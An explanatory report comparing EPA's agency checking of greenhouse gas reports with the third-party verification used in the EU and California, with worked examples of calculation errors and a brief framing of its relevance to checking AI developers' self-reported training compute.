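# Agency Checking and Third-Party Verification in Emissions Reporting, and Their Fit for AI Developers

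## Emissions reports and the three ways to check them

Government greenhouse gas reporting programs require large industrial sites to report, usually once a year, how much carbon dioxide and other warming gases they released. The companies calculate the figures themselves. Governments use the figures to plan climate policy and, in some places, to charge for each tonne emitted, so each program needs a way to check them. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs automated tests on the reports, and its staff follow up on apparent errors. The European Union and California instead require each large reporter (the company or facility that must submit the report) to hire an accredited private firm to examine its report.

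Governments that regulate artificial intelligence face the same choice about who checks a company's figures. Some AI laws depend on a developer's own figure for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If nobody checks that figure, the developer's own calculation can determine whether the law covers the developer.

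### What a report contains

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is a good example. *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists what each annual report must contain. A facility reports its total emissions for the year in metric tons of CO2 equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. It also breaks emissions down by gas and type of source, and adds data for individual units or processes. If the operator used a prescribed procedure to fill in missing measurements, it must name each parameter affected and give the number of hours the procedure was used. The facility must keep supporting records for at least three years, including a list of every unit for which it calculated emissions, and EPA can ask for them.

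Most of the figures come out of a multiplication. When EPA drafted the rule, most facilities had no instruments for measuring greenhouse gases in the chimney. Operators therefore start from activity data, a record of something the site did, such as burning fuel. They multiply it by an emission factor, the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases. For fuel, the simplest method in eCFR's *General Stationary Fuel Combustion Sources* is:

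CO2 (metric tons) = 0.001 × fuel burned × heat content of the fuel × emission factor

For example, a plant might burn 500 million standard cubic feet of natural gas in a year. The default heat content is 0.001026 million British thermal units (mmBtu) per cubic foot, so the gas supplies 513,000 mmBtu. At the default factor of 53.06 kilograms of CO2 per mmBtu, the plant emits about 27.2 million kilograms. Multiplying by 0.001 converts this to roughly 27,220 metric tons.

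Two of the three inputs here come from a table in the regulation, and the third, the fuel quantity, comes from the plant. Anyone who has that quantity can redo the calculation in a minute, but checking whether the plant burned 500 million cubic feet requires the meter or the gas supplier's bills.

The regulation also allows more exacting methods. An operator may replace the default heat content with measured values, or measure the fuel's carbon content and multiply by 44/12, the weight ratio of a CO2 molecule to a carbon atom. In the most exacting method, monitors in the chimney record the CO2 concentration and gas flow every hour, and the operator adds up the hourly emissions. Reporters can generally choose among several methods and may switch from year to year if they meet the conditions, according to EPA's *GHGRP Methodology and Verification*. A reported figure can therefore change from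 one year to the next even if actual emissions don't. The more exacting methods also give a checker more to examine on site, including fuel samples, flow meters and calibration records.

### The three options of 2009

In its proposed rule of April 2009, EPA considered three ways to check such reports. All three begin with self-certification, a signed statement by the reporter that the report is true, accurate and complete. The owners and operators appoint one person, the designated representative, whose signature binds them. Under eCFR's *Authorization and responsibilities of the designated representative*, that person certifies the report under penalty of law and acknowledges that false statements or omissions can bring a fine or imprisonment. But the signer vouches for the figures only "to the best of my knowledge and belief". A manager who trusts a faulty meter can sign in good conscience,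 so the signature discourages lying but does much less to prevent unnoticed errors.

Under the first option, EPA would receive the totals and the signature with no further checks, and the fuel records, production rates and laboratory results would stay at the facility. This option was the least burdensome for everyone. Some commenters on the proposal favored it. They argued that the signature would make reporters careful enough and that a program with no duty to cut emissions needed nothing more. EPA objected that unchecked data would be less accurate and less consistent, and that the public would have less reason to trust them.

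Under the second option, self-certification with third-party verification, the reporter would also hire an independent private firm to review its monitoring records, data collection methods and calculations. The verifier would then state that the report was free of material misstatement, meaning any error or omission large enough under the program's rules to stop a verifier from approving the report. Verifiers usually offer reasonable assurance of this, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The reporter would send the supporting data to the verifier and not to EPA. EPA would have to accredit the verifiers, screen them for conflicts of interest and audit their work.

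The third option was self-certification with checking by EPA, or agency checking for short. The reporter sends the agency the supporting data along with the totals. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) describes how the procedure came to work. Software runs electronic checks, which test the data against a range, a formula, earlier years, similar reporters or another dataset. For example, one check tests whether a unit's operating hours for the year fall between 0 and 8,784, the number of hours in a leap year. If a submitted report fails a check, the software flags a possible error for EPA staff to review. If they still suspect an error after their review, they contact the reporter, who either explains the figure or corrects it and resubmits the report.

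EPA chose the third option and kept it in its final rule, *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009). The agency also planned site audits to inspect instruments, records and staff practice at selected facilities, but not at every facility every year. Private verifiers under contract to EPA might carry out these audits, so private examiners could work under either the second or the third option. The two options differ in who picks and pays the examiner, and in whether the government receives the detailed data.

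In the final rule, EPA based its choice on the scope of this program and the intended uses of the data. It said that other approaches may suit other programs better, and that it did not mean to suggest third-party verification cannot produce accurate data.

### Mistakes, omissions and false reports

A report can be wrong in several ways, and a method that finds one kind of fault may be nearly blind to another.

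Errors in emissions reports are usually honest mistakes. If the gas meter at the plant described above read 10 percent low, the same formula would give about 24,500 metric tons. That is below EPA's general reporting threshold of 25,000, so a new plant relying on that meter would conclude that it didn't have to report. Using the wrong line of the table can cause a larger error. On the default values, a short ton of bituminous coal yields about 2,325 kilograms of CO2 and a short ton of subbituminous coal about 1,676, so an operator who mistakes bituminous coal for subbituminous understates the emissions by 28 percent. Many commenters on the 2009 proposal warned that reporters acting in good faith would make errors that neither they nor EPA would notice until after submission. EPA agreed, and gave reporters 45 days after discovering an error to submit a corrected report.

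Omissions are harder to see because they don't produce an odd number in the report. If an operator forgets a boiler, the figures for the other boilers can still be correct. Programs also differ in what counts as an omission. EPA's rule does not require operators to report emissions from sources for which it gives no method, such as coal piles, and a voluntary program of the US Department of Energy let reporters leave out up to three percent of a facility's emissions. The report looks the same whether an operator leaves out a source by oversight or on purpose.

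Someone who deliberately falsifies a report tries to make the figures look right. For example, a manager might lower the fuel quantity by a fifth every month of every year and then apply the formula correctly. The months would add up to the annual total, the total would match the reported fuel, and no year would stand out from the one before. This is a consistent false report, in which the figures agree with one another but not with the facts. To expose it, a checker needs evidence that the manager did not write, such as the supplier's invoices, a meter reading, or a return the company filed with another agency for another purpose.

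The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) uses one word, "misstatement", for any "omission, misrepresentation or error" in the reported data. This makes sense for a verifier, who has to decide whether a figure is good enough to approve and can often do so without settling why it is wrong. But the cause matters a great deal to someone choosing between methods of checking. A reporter who has made an honest mistake will usually hand over the records that reveal it, whereas one who is lying has a reason to withhold or alter them. A large number of corrected errors is therefore good evidence that a method finds mistakes but rather weak evidence that it would catch fraud.

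### Four programs

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is meant to improve understanding of where greenhouse gases come from and to guide policies to reduce them, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) Implementation* (2023). Its rule does not require anyone to cut emissions or attach a payment to reported tonnes. The program covers 41 categories of reporters and, according to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), over 8,000 facilities. EPA proposed in 2025 to end most of the program and has not yet made a final decision.

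The EU Emissions Trading System puts a price on reported emissions. It covers industrial installations, aircraft operators and shipping companies across the member states and three neighboring countries. According to the European Commission's description of the yearly cycle, the operator of an industrial installation gets a monitoring plan approved, monitors emissions for a calendar year, and has an accredited verifier examine its report, which is due by March 31. By September 30 the operator must surrender enough allowances, which are tradable permits to emit, to match its reported emissions. An operator that falls short pays a penalty of €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered by an allowance, and the authorities publish its name. An operator therefore saves the price of an allowance for every tonne it leaves out of its report. Despite this incentive to underreport, not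 every operator has to hire a verifier. An aircraft operator that emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year can submit a report generated automatically from the data of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, with no further verification.

California also combines a trading program with hired verifiers, on a smaller scale. In 2009, EPA expected its national program to have substantially more reporters than any existing state program. The California and EPA programs share some calculation methods, because California's regulation incorporates provisions of the federal reporting rule as they stood on fixed dates, according to the National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). A large plant in California may therefore report much the same emissions to both the state and EPA, with only the state report including a verifier's statement.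 EPA foresaw such overlaps in 2009 and decided to check every report itself so that all reporters would be treated the same.

Among these three programs, governments use hired verifiers only where each tonne costs money, but a price on emissions does not by itself oblige them to. In the US Acid Rain Program, a trading program for sulfur dioxide from power plants, companies pay for what they report, yet EPA does the checking. A designated representative signs the data, the agency reviews them electronically, and auditors visit plants whose figures stand out. EPA called the program "highly successful" when it took it as the model for greenhouse gas reporting, though the agency was judging its own work. It is less clear how far the model carries over to greenhouse gases. Coal-fired plants in the Acid Rain Program measure their sulfur dioxide with monitors in the chimney and report hourly data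 every quarter, while most greenhouse gas reporters multiply a year's fuel use by a factor, which leaves their checkers far fewer readings to compare.

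## The case for checking by the agency, as the US federal program does it

EPA's checks begin while the reporter is still entering figures, usually weeks before anyone at the agency looks at the report. Reporters use a website called the Electronic Greenhouse Gas Reporting Tool (e-GGRT). About 10 percent upload a prepared data file, and the rest fill in online forms or spreadsheets, according to EPA's training slides, *Introduction to e-GGRT System Overview* (2025).

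### From data entry to signature

If a plant reported the year before, e-GGRT carries over its list of boilers and fuels, and the operator adds the new year's quantities. The software calculates emissions as the operator types. An operator who disagrees with the result can enter a different one.

If a page lacks an entry that e-GGRT needs in order to continue, the software won't save the page. If a figure is outside the expected range, the software shows a warning, but the operator can still submit the report unchanged. A stop sign marks a critical error, usually an incomplete item or an impossible value, which the operator has to fix before submitting. EPA calls the tests behind these stop signs "stopper" checks. For example, *Critical Validation Checks for Subpart R*, EPA's list for lead producers, includes a check that blocks a report if the operator has listed a unit with a continuous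 emissions monitor but has not entered the monitor's location. An operator who thinks a stop sign is wrong can ask EPA's help desk to look into it.

Other tests compare one part of the report with another, or this year's figures with last year's, so they can run only after the operator has entered everything. The operator can then comment on each remaining warning. Comments are optional, but EPA tells reporters that they "may help you avoid questions". For example, the operator of a plant that was idle for four months can explain the low fuel figure before anyone asks.

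EPA's *Report Verification* compares these early checks to tax software, which warns people about likely problems before they file. Errors that an operator corrects at this point never reach EPA, so the agency's counts of follow-ups leave them out. These errors probably include many of the simplest mistakes. But a report that triggers no warnings can still be wrong. EPA's *Subpart Validation Report*, a help page, cautions that the results do not show that the reporter has entered everything required or complied with the rule.

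Once the operator has dealt with the stop signs, the designated representative signs the certification and submits the report.

### What happens after submission

EPA then runs a further set of checks, many of them too complex to run during data entry. Some apply to every report and others only to one industry. They fall into five types:

- Range checks compare a single figure with fixed limits. The test of annual operating hours is one of these.
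- Statistical checks compare all similar facilities and pick out the ones that differ from the rest. Suppose most cement plants report between 0.8 and 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product. A plant that reports 0.4 will stand out, even if its emissions and its output each look normal.
- Algorithm checks test whether figures within a report fit together, for example whether four quarters add up to the annual total.
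- Outside data checks compare the report with figures the facility gave to someone else, such as the US Department of Energy. Under the rule in eCFR, each facility must state whether it has a plant code from the department's statistics office or from EPA's own power-plant program, which should make the records easier to match.
- Year-to-year checks look for changes in the same figure between reports. If a refinery's emissions fall by 60 percent, the check flags the drop, whether the company shut a unit or left it out of the report.

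If EPA staff decide that a flagged figure needs an explanation, they write to the reporter through a secure message folder in e-GGRT. They typically start sending these messages in early May for reports due at the end of March.

The reporter then has 45 days to submit a corrected report or show that the figure contains no substantive error. A substantive error is one that affects the quantity of emissions reported or prevents EPA from verifying the data. According to an EPA help page, the 45 days include time spent waiting for the agency to reply. A reporter who asks before the period runs out gets 30 more days automatically. EPA can grant further time, up to 180 days after its first notice, if the reporter shows that it can't gather the data sooner.

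EPA has used this procedure on a large scale. *Evaluation of Alternative Verification Approaches For Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule Subparts*, an agency memorandum (Grogan-McCulloch, 2013), gives figures for the program's first two years. For 2010, EPA had about 1,400 checks and followed up with about 2,360 of 6,700 facilities, or 35 percent. For 2011, it had about 3,700 checks and followed up with about 3,440 of 8,000, or 43 percent. New industries joined the program in 2011, and EPA could compare many reports with an earlier year for the first time, so the increase does not necessarily mean that reporting got worse.

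These counts cover facilities that EPA contacted about possible errors, and some of the flagged figures were presumably correct. But Grogan-McCulloch noted that reporters resubmitted "numerous corrected reports", and concluded that a signature alone would not be enough. That seems right, because the designated representatives had already certified those reports before EPA questioned them. The counts also leave out errors that no check flagged. EPA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, later tested the electronic checks directly.

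### A unit error in a gas plant's report

The five types of check differ a good deal in what they can find. Suppose a plant burns 1,000,000 mmBtu of natural gas in a year. At the default factor of 53.06 kilograms of CO2 per mmBtu, it emits 53,060 tonnes.

This is about 975 million cubic feet of gas. Gas companies often bill in thousands of cubic feet, so the plant's bills for the year might add up to 975,000. If the operator copies that number into a field that expects cubic feet, the heat content comes out at about 1,000 mmBtu and the emissions at 53 tonnes. If the operator instead multiplies by 1,000 when the figure is already in cubic feet, the report shows a billion mmBtu and 53 million tonnes.

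Recalculating the emissions does not reveal either error, because the operator has applied the formula correctly to the wrong quantity. Adding up the months does not help if the operator made the same mistake in all twelve. To find the error, a checker has to compare the fuel figure with something else.

The agency could check the reported figure against the size of the equipment. Reporters must state each unit's maximum rated heat input, according to the eCFR. Suppose the plant's only unit is rated at 150 mmBtu per hour. Running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a normal year, it could burn 1,314,000 mmBtu. The true figure is 76 percent of that maximum. Burning a billion mmBtu would take about 760 years at full power, so comparing the high figure with the rating exposes the error. The low figure is harder to catch this way because it represents less than seven hours at full power, which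 would be normal for a backup boiler.

The table shows how each type of check would deal with the two errors, assuming that EPA sets sensible limits.

| Type of check | Fuel figure 1,000 times too high | Fuel figure 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Catches it | Probably misses it, since small boilers burn this little |
| Statistical | Catches it | Catches it if the check compares fuel use relative to capacity |
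| Algorithm | Catches it by comparison with the unit's rating | Misses it, since the figure is below the maximum |
| Outside data | Catches it if the plant reported its fuel use correctly elsewhere | Catches it on the same condition |
| Year-to-year | Catches it unless last year's report had the same error | Catches it on the same condition |

Several checks would flag the low figure for an established plant, and the year-to-year check would show a drop of 99.9 percent. A new plant has no earlier report for comparison. Its operator would also see annual emissions of 53 tonnes, far below the reporting threshold, and might not file a report.

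Small errors are harder to detect. The rule in eCFR generally requires fuel flow meters to be accurate within 5 percent when the operator calibrates them. A meter that reads 4 percent low meets this standard, and the plant would report 50,938 tonnes, about 2,100 too few. None of the five types of check could easily distinguish this shortfall from the effect of a mild winter. Even a comparison with the Department of Energy's figure would not help if that figure came from the same meter. The electronic checks are good at finding gross errors in filed reports, so the case for agency checking rests largely on the view that such errors matter most in a program of this kind.

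### EPA's reasons in 2009

EPA said in the final rule that it wanted high-quality data and a "level playing field" for reporters. Its first argument for doing the checking itself was that a central system would make trends and outliers easier to see. A verifier working for one cement plant sees that plant's records and perhaps those of a few other clients, while EPA receives reports from all the cement plants in the program and can use them to decide which plants to examine more closely. EPA also expected its methods to improve as it gained experience with the reports, and the growth from 1,400 checks to 3,700 in one year gives that expectation some support.

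This is probably EPA's strongest argument. It supports having the agency collect detailed data, but it doesn't show that verifiers would add nothing. EPA expected to run its own consistency checks even if verifiers had already examined the reports.

Its second argument was speed. Many commenters wanted the 2010 data soon, and EPA estimated that hired verifiers would take three to six months after the first submission. The agency would then need time for its own review. Grogan-McCulloch explained that the two reviews could not sensibly run at once because a facility might get duplicate or conflicting questions from EPA and its verifier. In the program's first years, EPA had taken about four months to check the data before publishing them. Grogan-McCulloch estimated that with verifiers, publication would come eight to ten months after the March 31 deadline.

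The advantage disappears if the agency itself is late. EPA (2026) moves the deadline for 2025 reports to March 10, 2027, more than eleven months after the usual date, while the agency considers ending most of the program. According to the National Law Review, EPA said it made the change partly because it could not get e-GGRT ready for an earlier deadline in October.

EPA's third argument was that supervising verifiers would take too much work. The agency would have had to accredit them, write verification procedures, and screen for conflicts of interest, which could mean a separate decision each time a reporter hired a firm. Even with an existing accreditation body, EPA would still have needed criteria suited to its own rule. In 2013 Grogan-McCulloch added that building this system would take several years and would not use the thousands of checks EPA had already written. That is a good reason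 for an agency with a working system not to switch, but a weaker one for a government that has neither system and would have to build one.

The fourth argument was cost to reporters. EPA would have required every facility to have its report verified every year, and it judged that the total cost would be substantial in a program much larger than any state's. Most reporting companies preferred EPA's approach, and many of its supporters gave cost as their reason. Their support shows that agency checking was acceptable to reporters, but it is weak evidence that third-party verification was unnecessary, because reporters would have had to pay for it.

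Other commenters wanted third-party verification. Many said that verifiers in existing programs had led companies to correct inaccurate reports. Some doubted that EPA would have time to check so many reports with so much supporting data. EPA answered that software would do most of the first review and staff would follow up on selected problems. The figures for 2010 and 2011 suggest that the agency could handle the volume, at least to the extent of contacting thousands of facilities a year.

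They don't show that EPA could examine many facilities closely. Grogan-McCulloch argued against relying on inspections alone because 100 site visits a year would reach only 1.25 percent of the 8,000 or so reporters. EPA's own approach has the same limit. Someone has to visit a plant to find a badly installed meter or a boiler missing from the list, and most plants would probably go many years without a visit.

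EPA argued against hiring verifiers mainly on grounds of consistency, speed, administration and cost. It conceded that verifiers can deliver accurate data, and did not claim that its own approach would be more accurate. It called verifiers appropriate for many state and regional programs with a broader scope, and said a different approach from its own might be needed for some kinds of program, including carbon offsets (credits for emission cuts made elsewhere) and reports on a whole company's carbon footprint.

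### Checking inputs that EPA does not collect

Some commenters in 2009 also worried that EPA would have to collect confidential business information, which did turn out to be a serious difficulty. To check a calculation, the agency needs its inputs, such as the amount of raw material a factory used. The Clean Air Act lets companies claim confidentiality for many kinds of information but not for "emission data". In 2010 EPA proposed to treat the inputs to its emission equations as emission data, which would have opened them to the public.

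Many companies objected that their competitors could learn from these inputs. EPA postponed collecting them, some until 2013 and the rest until 2015, and in the meantime ran its checks on other data. EPA then examined whether each input was already public and whether disclosing it would harm the company. For the sensitive ones, it looked for another way to calculate emissions or to check the result.

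Grogan-McCulloch weighed three designs for software that could check the inputs without reporting them to EPA:

- In the first design, reporters would install a program on their own computers. No inputs would leave the company, but the program could not easily compare them with the annual report. Petrochemical plants, for example, report annual production to EPA and use monthly production as an input. The months should add up to the year, and a separate program would have trouble testing this.
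- The second design would store the inputs at EPA in encrypted form, with a key that only the reporter held. Some companies might distrust the arrangement, and a reporter who lost the key would have to enter the data again.
- In the third design, the software would run inside e-GGRT and discard the inputs at the end of each session.

EPA chose the third design, now called the Inputs Verification Tool, in its *Revisions to Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements, and Confidentiality Determinations* (2014). The operator enters the inputs, and the tool calculates the emissions and adds them to the report. It also checks whether the inputs are complete, within expected ranges and consistent with other reported data. An operator who thinks a warning from these checks is mistaken can explain why. If the operator replaces the calculated emissions with another figure, the tool records the discrepancy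 for EPA to follow up.

When the operator submits the report, EPA receives a summary of the test results but not the inputs. e-GGRT keeps only this summary and the calculated emissions, according to EPA's *About the Inputs Verifier Tool*, while the operator saves the inputs in a file on a local computer. The facility must keep its records for five years instead of the usual three, with the inputs in the tool's own format. An inspector who visits the facility can then redo the calculation quickly and compare several years.

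The 2014 rule covered 23 categories of emission source. EPA dropped its plan to collect 378 sensitive inputs and instead required reporters to enter 324 of them into the tool. The other 54 were redundant or unnecessary for checking. Another 151 inputs raised no disclosure concerns, and EPA collected them as planned.

One commenter argued that the tool was unnecessary because EPA's interim checks had worked well and errors would become rare as reporters gained experience. EPA replied that checking the inputs would be more precise. Landfill operators objected to having to use the tool for a single fuel figure, which they were willing to disclose and which accounted for less than 1 percent of their industry's reported emissions. EPA agreed, and now lets most fuel-burning sources choose between using the tool and giving up confidentiality. Certain power producers must report their inputs, because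 the state commissions that regulate their prices already make them disclose fuel costs.

The tool would keep very little of the gas plant's data secret. EPA notes in its instructions that even a large unit may use the simplest calculation method for natural gas. If the unit burns only natural gas and the operator uses the default values, anyone who knows its emissions can calculate how much fuel it burned. The tool protects more in other industries, where emissions depend on several inputs that only the company knows.

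The Inputs Verification Tool shows that an agency can check a calculation without holding the data behind it. But EPA can't compare one factory's hidden inputs with another's, and if its staff think of a better test next year, they can't run it on last year's inputs. EPA partly made up for this by requiring some reporters to submit additional, less sensitive data. For the inputs in the tool, though, it no longer has the national dataset that was its first argument for checking the reports itself. The tool, like any recalculation, also can't show whether the inputs are true.

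### Instrument tests in the Acid Rain Program

EPA has better information about measurement in the Acid Rain Program, its model for greenhouse gas reporting. Power plant operators who use continuous monitors in the chimney must write a monitoring plan, calibrate the equipment to required specifications and test it often.

One of the tests is a seven-day calibration test, in which the operator feeds the monitor a gas of known concentration each day and records how far off the reading is. Another is the relative accuracy test audit, in which a test team measures the gas in the same chimney by a separate reference method and compares the results with the monitor's readings.

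EPA runs electronic checks on both the test records and the emissions data. EPA's *ECMPS QA/Cert Data Check Specifications* (2022) describes the checks on test records. In one of them, the software reports a critical error if the operator leaves blank the reason for a seven-day calibration test. The checks on emissions data fill the 985 pages of EPA's *ECMPS Emissions Check Specifications* (2024), and one group of them covers the status of each monitor's accuracy audit. EPA's software can therefore flag a reading because of the instrument's condition, even if the reading looks normal.

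Federal staff, state staff, or EPA contractors carry out the program's site audits. EPA trains the government auditors and gives a field manual to both government and private auditors.

EPA also set calibration rules for greenhouse gas reporters. If a flow meter fails its calibration, the operator must treat the meter's data as invalid from that hour until the meter passes, and use the prescribed procedure for missing data. The rule exempts the meters that fuel suppliers use for billing, as long as the supplier and the plant have no common owner. This is reasonable, since a supplier that sells gas by the cubic foot would lose money if the meter read low.

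The main difference is what EPA receives. Some power plants also use their Acid Rain monitoring to report CO2, so the same instrument tests support both reports. Most other greenhouse gas reporters keep their calibration results in their own files, and EPA sees them only if it asks.

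## The case for independent verifiers, as the EU and California use them

Every year, an industrial plant in the EU has to show an outside firm evidence that its meters are accurate enough. The firm also traces the reported emissions back to the original records and, in most cases, visits the plant. The European Commission sets out the procedure in Implementing Regulation 2018/2067, which it has amended several times. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) mainly added rules for two new kinds of report, on progress toward climate neutrality and on aviation's non-CO2 warming effects, and left the steps for industrial emissions reports largely unchanged.

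To see how these steps work, suppose that the gas-fired plant with emissions of 53,060 tonnes, described above, stood in the EU.

### From contract to verification plan

The plant has a monitoring plan, approved by the national authority, which lists the meters, calculation methods and procedures the operator will use. The verifier checks against this plan. If the plan itself breaks the EU's monitoring rules, the verifier must report that too, even though the authority approved it.

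The operator looks for a firm to verify its emissions report. Before accepting, the firm has to assess the risks of the job, estimate how much time it will take, and confirm that it has competent staff and that its accreditation covers this type of plant. A firm accredited only for gas-fired boilers can't verify an aluminum smelter or a cement kiln. The contract must let the firm charge for extra time if it finds errors or if the plant's data are more complicated than expected, because under a strictly fixed price it would lose money on every problem it investigated.

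The operator then gives the verifier its documents, including the emissions permit, the monitoring plan, correspondence with the authority and a description of how data get from the meters to the report. An operator that has changed verifiers must also supply the previous verifier's report, so that the new one knows what the last one criticized.

The verifier uses these documents for a strategic analysis, a first look at the size and complexity of the task. The verifier finds out what equipment the plant has, where each figure comes from, and whether the operator changed the monitoring plan during the year.

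Next comes a risk analysis, in which the verifier works out where the report is most likely to be wrong. The regulation distinguishes several risks:

- Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before anyone at the plant checks it. A fuel quantity that an employee copies by hand from a bill has a higher inherent risk than one that a meter sends straight to a database.
- Control risk is the risk that the plant's own checks fail to prevent or correct such an error in time.
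- Detection risk is the risk that the verifier misses it as well.

Together these determine the verification risk, the chance that the verifier gives the wrong opinion on a report that contains a material misstatement. The regulation gives no formula for it, but financial auditors often multiply the three. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a material error in the hand-copied figures, a 20 percent chance that the plant's own review misses it, and a 10 percent chance that the verifier does. The verification risk is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the verifier learns that nobody at the plant carries out the review, the control risk rises to 100 percent and the verification risk to 5 percent. To get back to 1 percent, the verifier has to cut its chance of missing the error from 10 percent to 2 percent, which means examining many more records. In practice nobody knows these probabilities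 precisely, but the example shows why a verifier should spend more time at a badly run plant.

The verifier then writes a verification plan with a schedule of the work, a plan for testing the operator's internal checks, and a plan for sampling data. If it finds new risks later, it has to revise the plan.

### Testing the records

The verifier must follow the data from their original source to the final report. At the gas-fired plant, it might start with a gas bill, find the same quantity in the operator's spreadsheet, repeat the unit conversion and the emissions calculation, and compare the result with the report. It must also cross-check figures against outside data.

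A verifier who checks the fuel bill can find the unit error discussed earlier, in which a new plant reports a thousandth of its true fuel use, because the bill shows the unit next to the quantity.

Verifiers also look for odd trends, outliers and gaps, much as EPA's software does. They do this before and during the detailed work, and again at the end to check that the operator has corrected the errors properly. When an operator explains an anomaly, the verifier has to obtain evidence for the explanation. If the operator filled a data gap with a method that the authority has not yet approved, the verifier checks that the method doesn't understate emissions.

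A verifier may check a sample of records rather than all of them if the risk analysis justifies it. How well sampling works depends on the kind of error. If the operator used the wrong unit in all twelve months, checking any one month will reveal the mistake. If only one month is wrong, a verifier who checks three months at random has a 25 percent chance of finding it. Checking six raises the chance to 50 percent.

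Sampling therefore works best against errors that recur, which electronic checks often miss because each year's figures look like the previous year's. An isolated error is more likely to escape a sample, but a large one should stand out in the monthly figures. When a sample contains an error, the verifier must investigate the cause, then decide whether to take a larger sample and which other data the operator has to correct. For example, one wrong bill may lead the verifier to check all the bills from that supplier.

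### The site visit and when a verifier can skip it

The regulation requires the verifier to visit the site to examine how the measuring devices work, interview staff, and check whether the monitoring plan covers every source of emissions. A verifier walking around the site has a reasonable chance of seeing a boiler that is missing from the plan. The verifier may also need to visit the company's headquarters if employees there compile the report.

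Some plants can go without a visit in some years. The verifier first has to conclude from its risk analysis that a visit is unnecessary and that it can reach all the relevant data remotely. The operator then asks the authority to approve this decision. Plants that the EU classes as low emitters, generally those below 25,000 tonnes a year, don't need the approval. The plant must also fit one of several descriptions. In simplified form, these are:

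- a small or medium-sized plant that burns only natural gas, apart from minor sources, and measures it with a legally controlled billing meter
- a small or medium-sized plant with one main fuel, standard emission factors and a simplified monitoring plan, whose fuel quantities come from billing meters or invoices
- a low emitter with similarly simple fuel data
- an unstaffed site that sends its meter readings to another location
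- a remote or inaccessible site, such as an offshore platform, that does the same

For the last two, someone must already have inspected the meters on site. The operator then has to show, with a signed document or date-stamped photographs, that nothing has changed since.

The gas-fired plant would probably fit the first description. Skipping the visit there is less risky if the billing meter measures all the gas that enters the site, because the bill then includes the fuel for a forgotten gas boiler. A visit would matter more for finding a diesel generator, whose fuel arrives by truck.

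The verifier must still visit a qualifying plant if it is verifying the plant's report for the first time, if the monitoring plan has changed significantly, or if it has not visited in either of the two preceding years. An operator that keeps the same verifier and changes little can therefore expect a visit at least every third year. If an emergency such as a pandemic prevents travel, the verifier may visit virtually with the authority's approval, but must go to the site in person as soon as it reasonably can.

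### Corrections and the verifier's opinion

When the verifier finds a misstatement, it tells the operator, who must correct it, however small. If the operator hasn't corrected every misstatement before the verifier finishes, the verifier must find out why and judge whether the remaining errors are material.

The verification report describes the misstatements that remain uncorrected. The verifier lists the corrected ones in its internal file, which the authority sees only on request. An authority that reads only the reports could therefore underestimate how many errors verifiers find. EPA's counts similarly leave out mistakes that operators fix during data entry.

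Before the firm issues its report, a second qualified person at the firm, who must not have taken part in the work, reviews the entire file. This reviewer checks that the team followed the rules and gathered enough evidence for reasonable assurance. The firm may not contract this review out.

The verifier then chooses one of four opinions. It may find the report satisfactory only if the report is free of material misstatements. Otherwise it states that the report contains uncorrected material misstatements, that it could not obtain enough evidence, or that breaches of the monitoring plan or permit leave the figures too unclear to judge. If an operator withholds records, the verifier can refuse to approve the report for lack of evidence, without proving that anything in it is false.

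In its report, the verifier also names the lead auditor and the internal reviewer, gives the dates of site visits, and gives its reasons if it skipped one. If the verifier sees ways to improve the plant's monitoring, it must recommend them, and the following year's verifier checks whether the operator has acted on them.

### How many tonnes make an error material

For an industrial plant, the threshold is 5 percent of total reported emissions in categories A and B, and 2 percent in category C, which covers the largest plants. The EU's separate monitoring regulation defines these categories by average annual emissions. Category A covers plants that emit up to 50,000 tonnes, category B those that emit more than 50,000 and up to 500,000 tonnes, and category C those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes.

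The table shows what this means in tonnes. The last column values the error at an illustrative allowance price of €70.

| Reported emissions (tonnes) | Threshold | Size of a material error (tonnes) | Value at €70 per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5% | more than 1,000 | more than €70,000 |
| 500,000 | 5% | more than 25,000 | more than €1.75 million |
| 600,000 | 2% | more than 12,000 | more than €840,000 |
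| 5,000,000 | 2% | more than 100,000 | more than €7 million |

The stricter percentage narrows the gap between small and large plants, but an error below the threshold at a very large plant can still exceed a small plant's entire emissions. At the 5-million-tonne plant, a 90,000-tonne error would be only 1.8 percent of emissions but worth €6.3 million.

The operator still has to correct such an error if the verifier finds it. The verifier may also call the error material despite its size, because of its nature or the circumstances in which it arose, for example if the operator refuses to fix an obvious understatement. The threshold mainly affects how thoroughly the verifier checks, because it helps determine how many records to sample. Reasonable assurance applies only to material misstatements, so a report can receive a satisfactory opinion without being accurate to the tonne.

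Measurement uncertainty also limits what verification can detect. The European Commission excludes permitted measurement uncertainty from its definition of a misstatement. A meter that reads 4 percent low would leave the gas-fired plant's report about 2,100 tonnes short. Even if the verifier counted that error as a misstatement, it would fall below the report's materiality threshold of about 2,550 tonnes. A verifier who checks the meter's calibration might well notice the problem, but could also miss it and approve the report.

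### What the public authority still does

After receiving a verified report, the authority can still check it, inspect the plant and demand the verifier's internal file, which contains the risk analysis, the test results and the reasons for treating errors as material or not. The regulation lets the authority decide how often to ask for the file. If an operator doesn't submit a satisfactory verified report on time, the EU's monitoring rules require the authority to estimate the emissions conservatively, so that the operator can't gain by failing verification.

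A separate public body, the national accreditation body, supervises the verifiers. Every year it visits each verifier's office, reads a sample of the verifier's files and watches some of the staff at work. Verifiers must announce by November 15 where and when they plan to carry out verifications, so it can choose which to attend. Accreditation lasts at most five years, after which the verifier must pass a new assessment.

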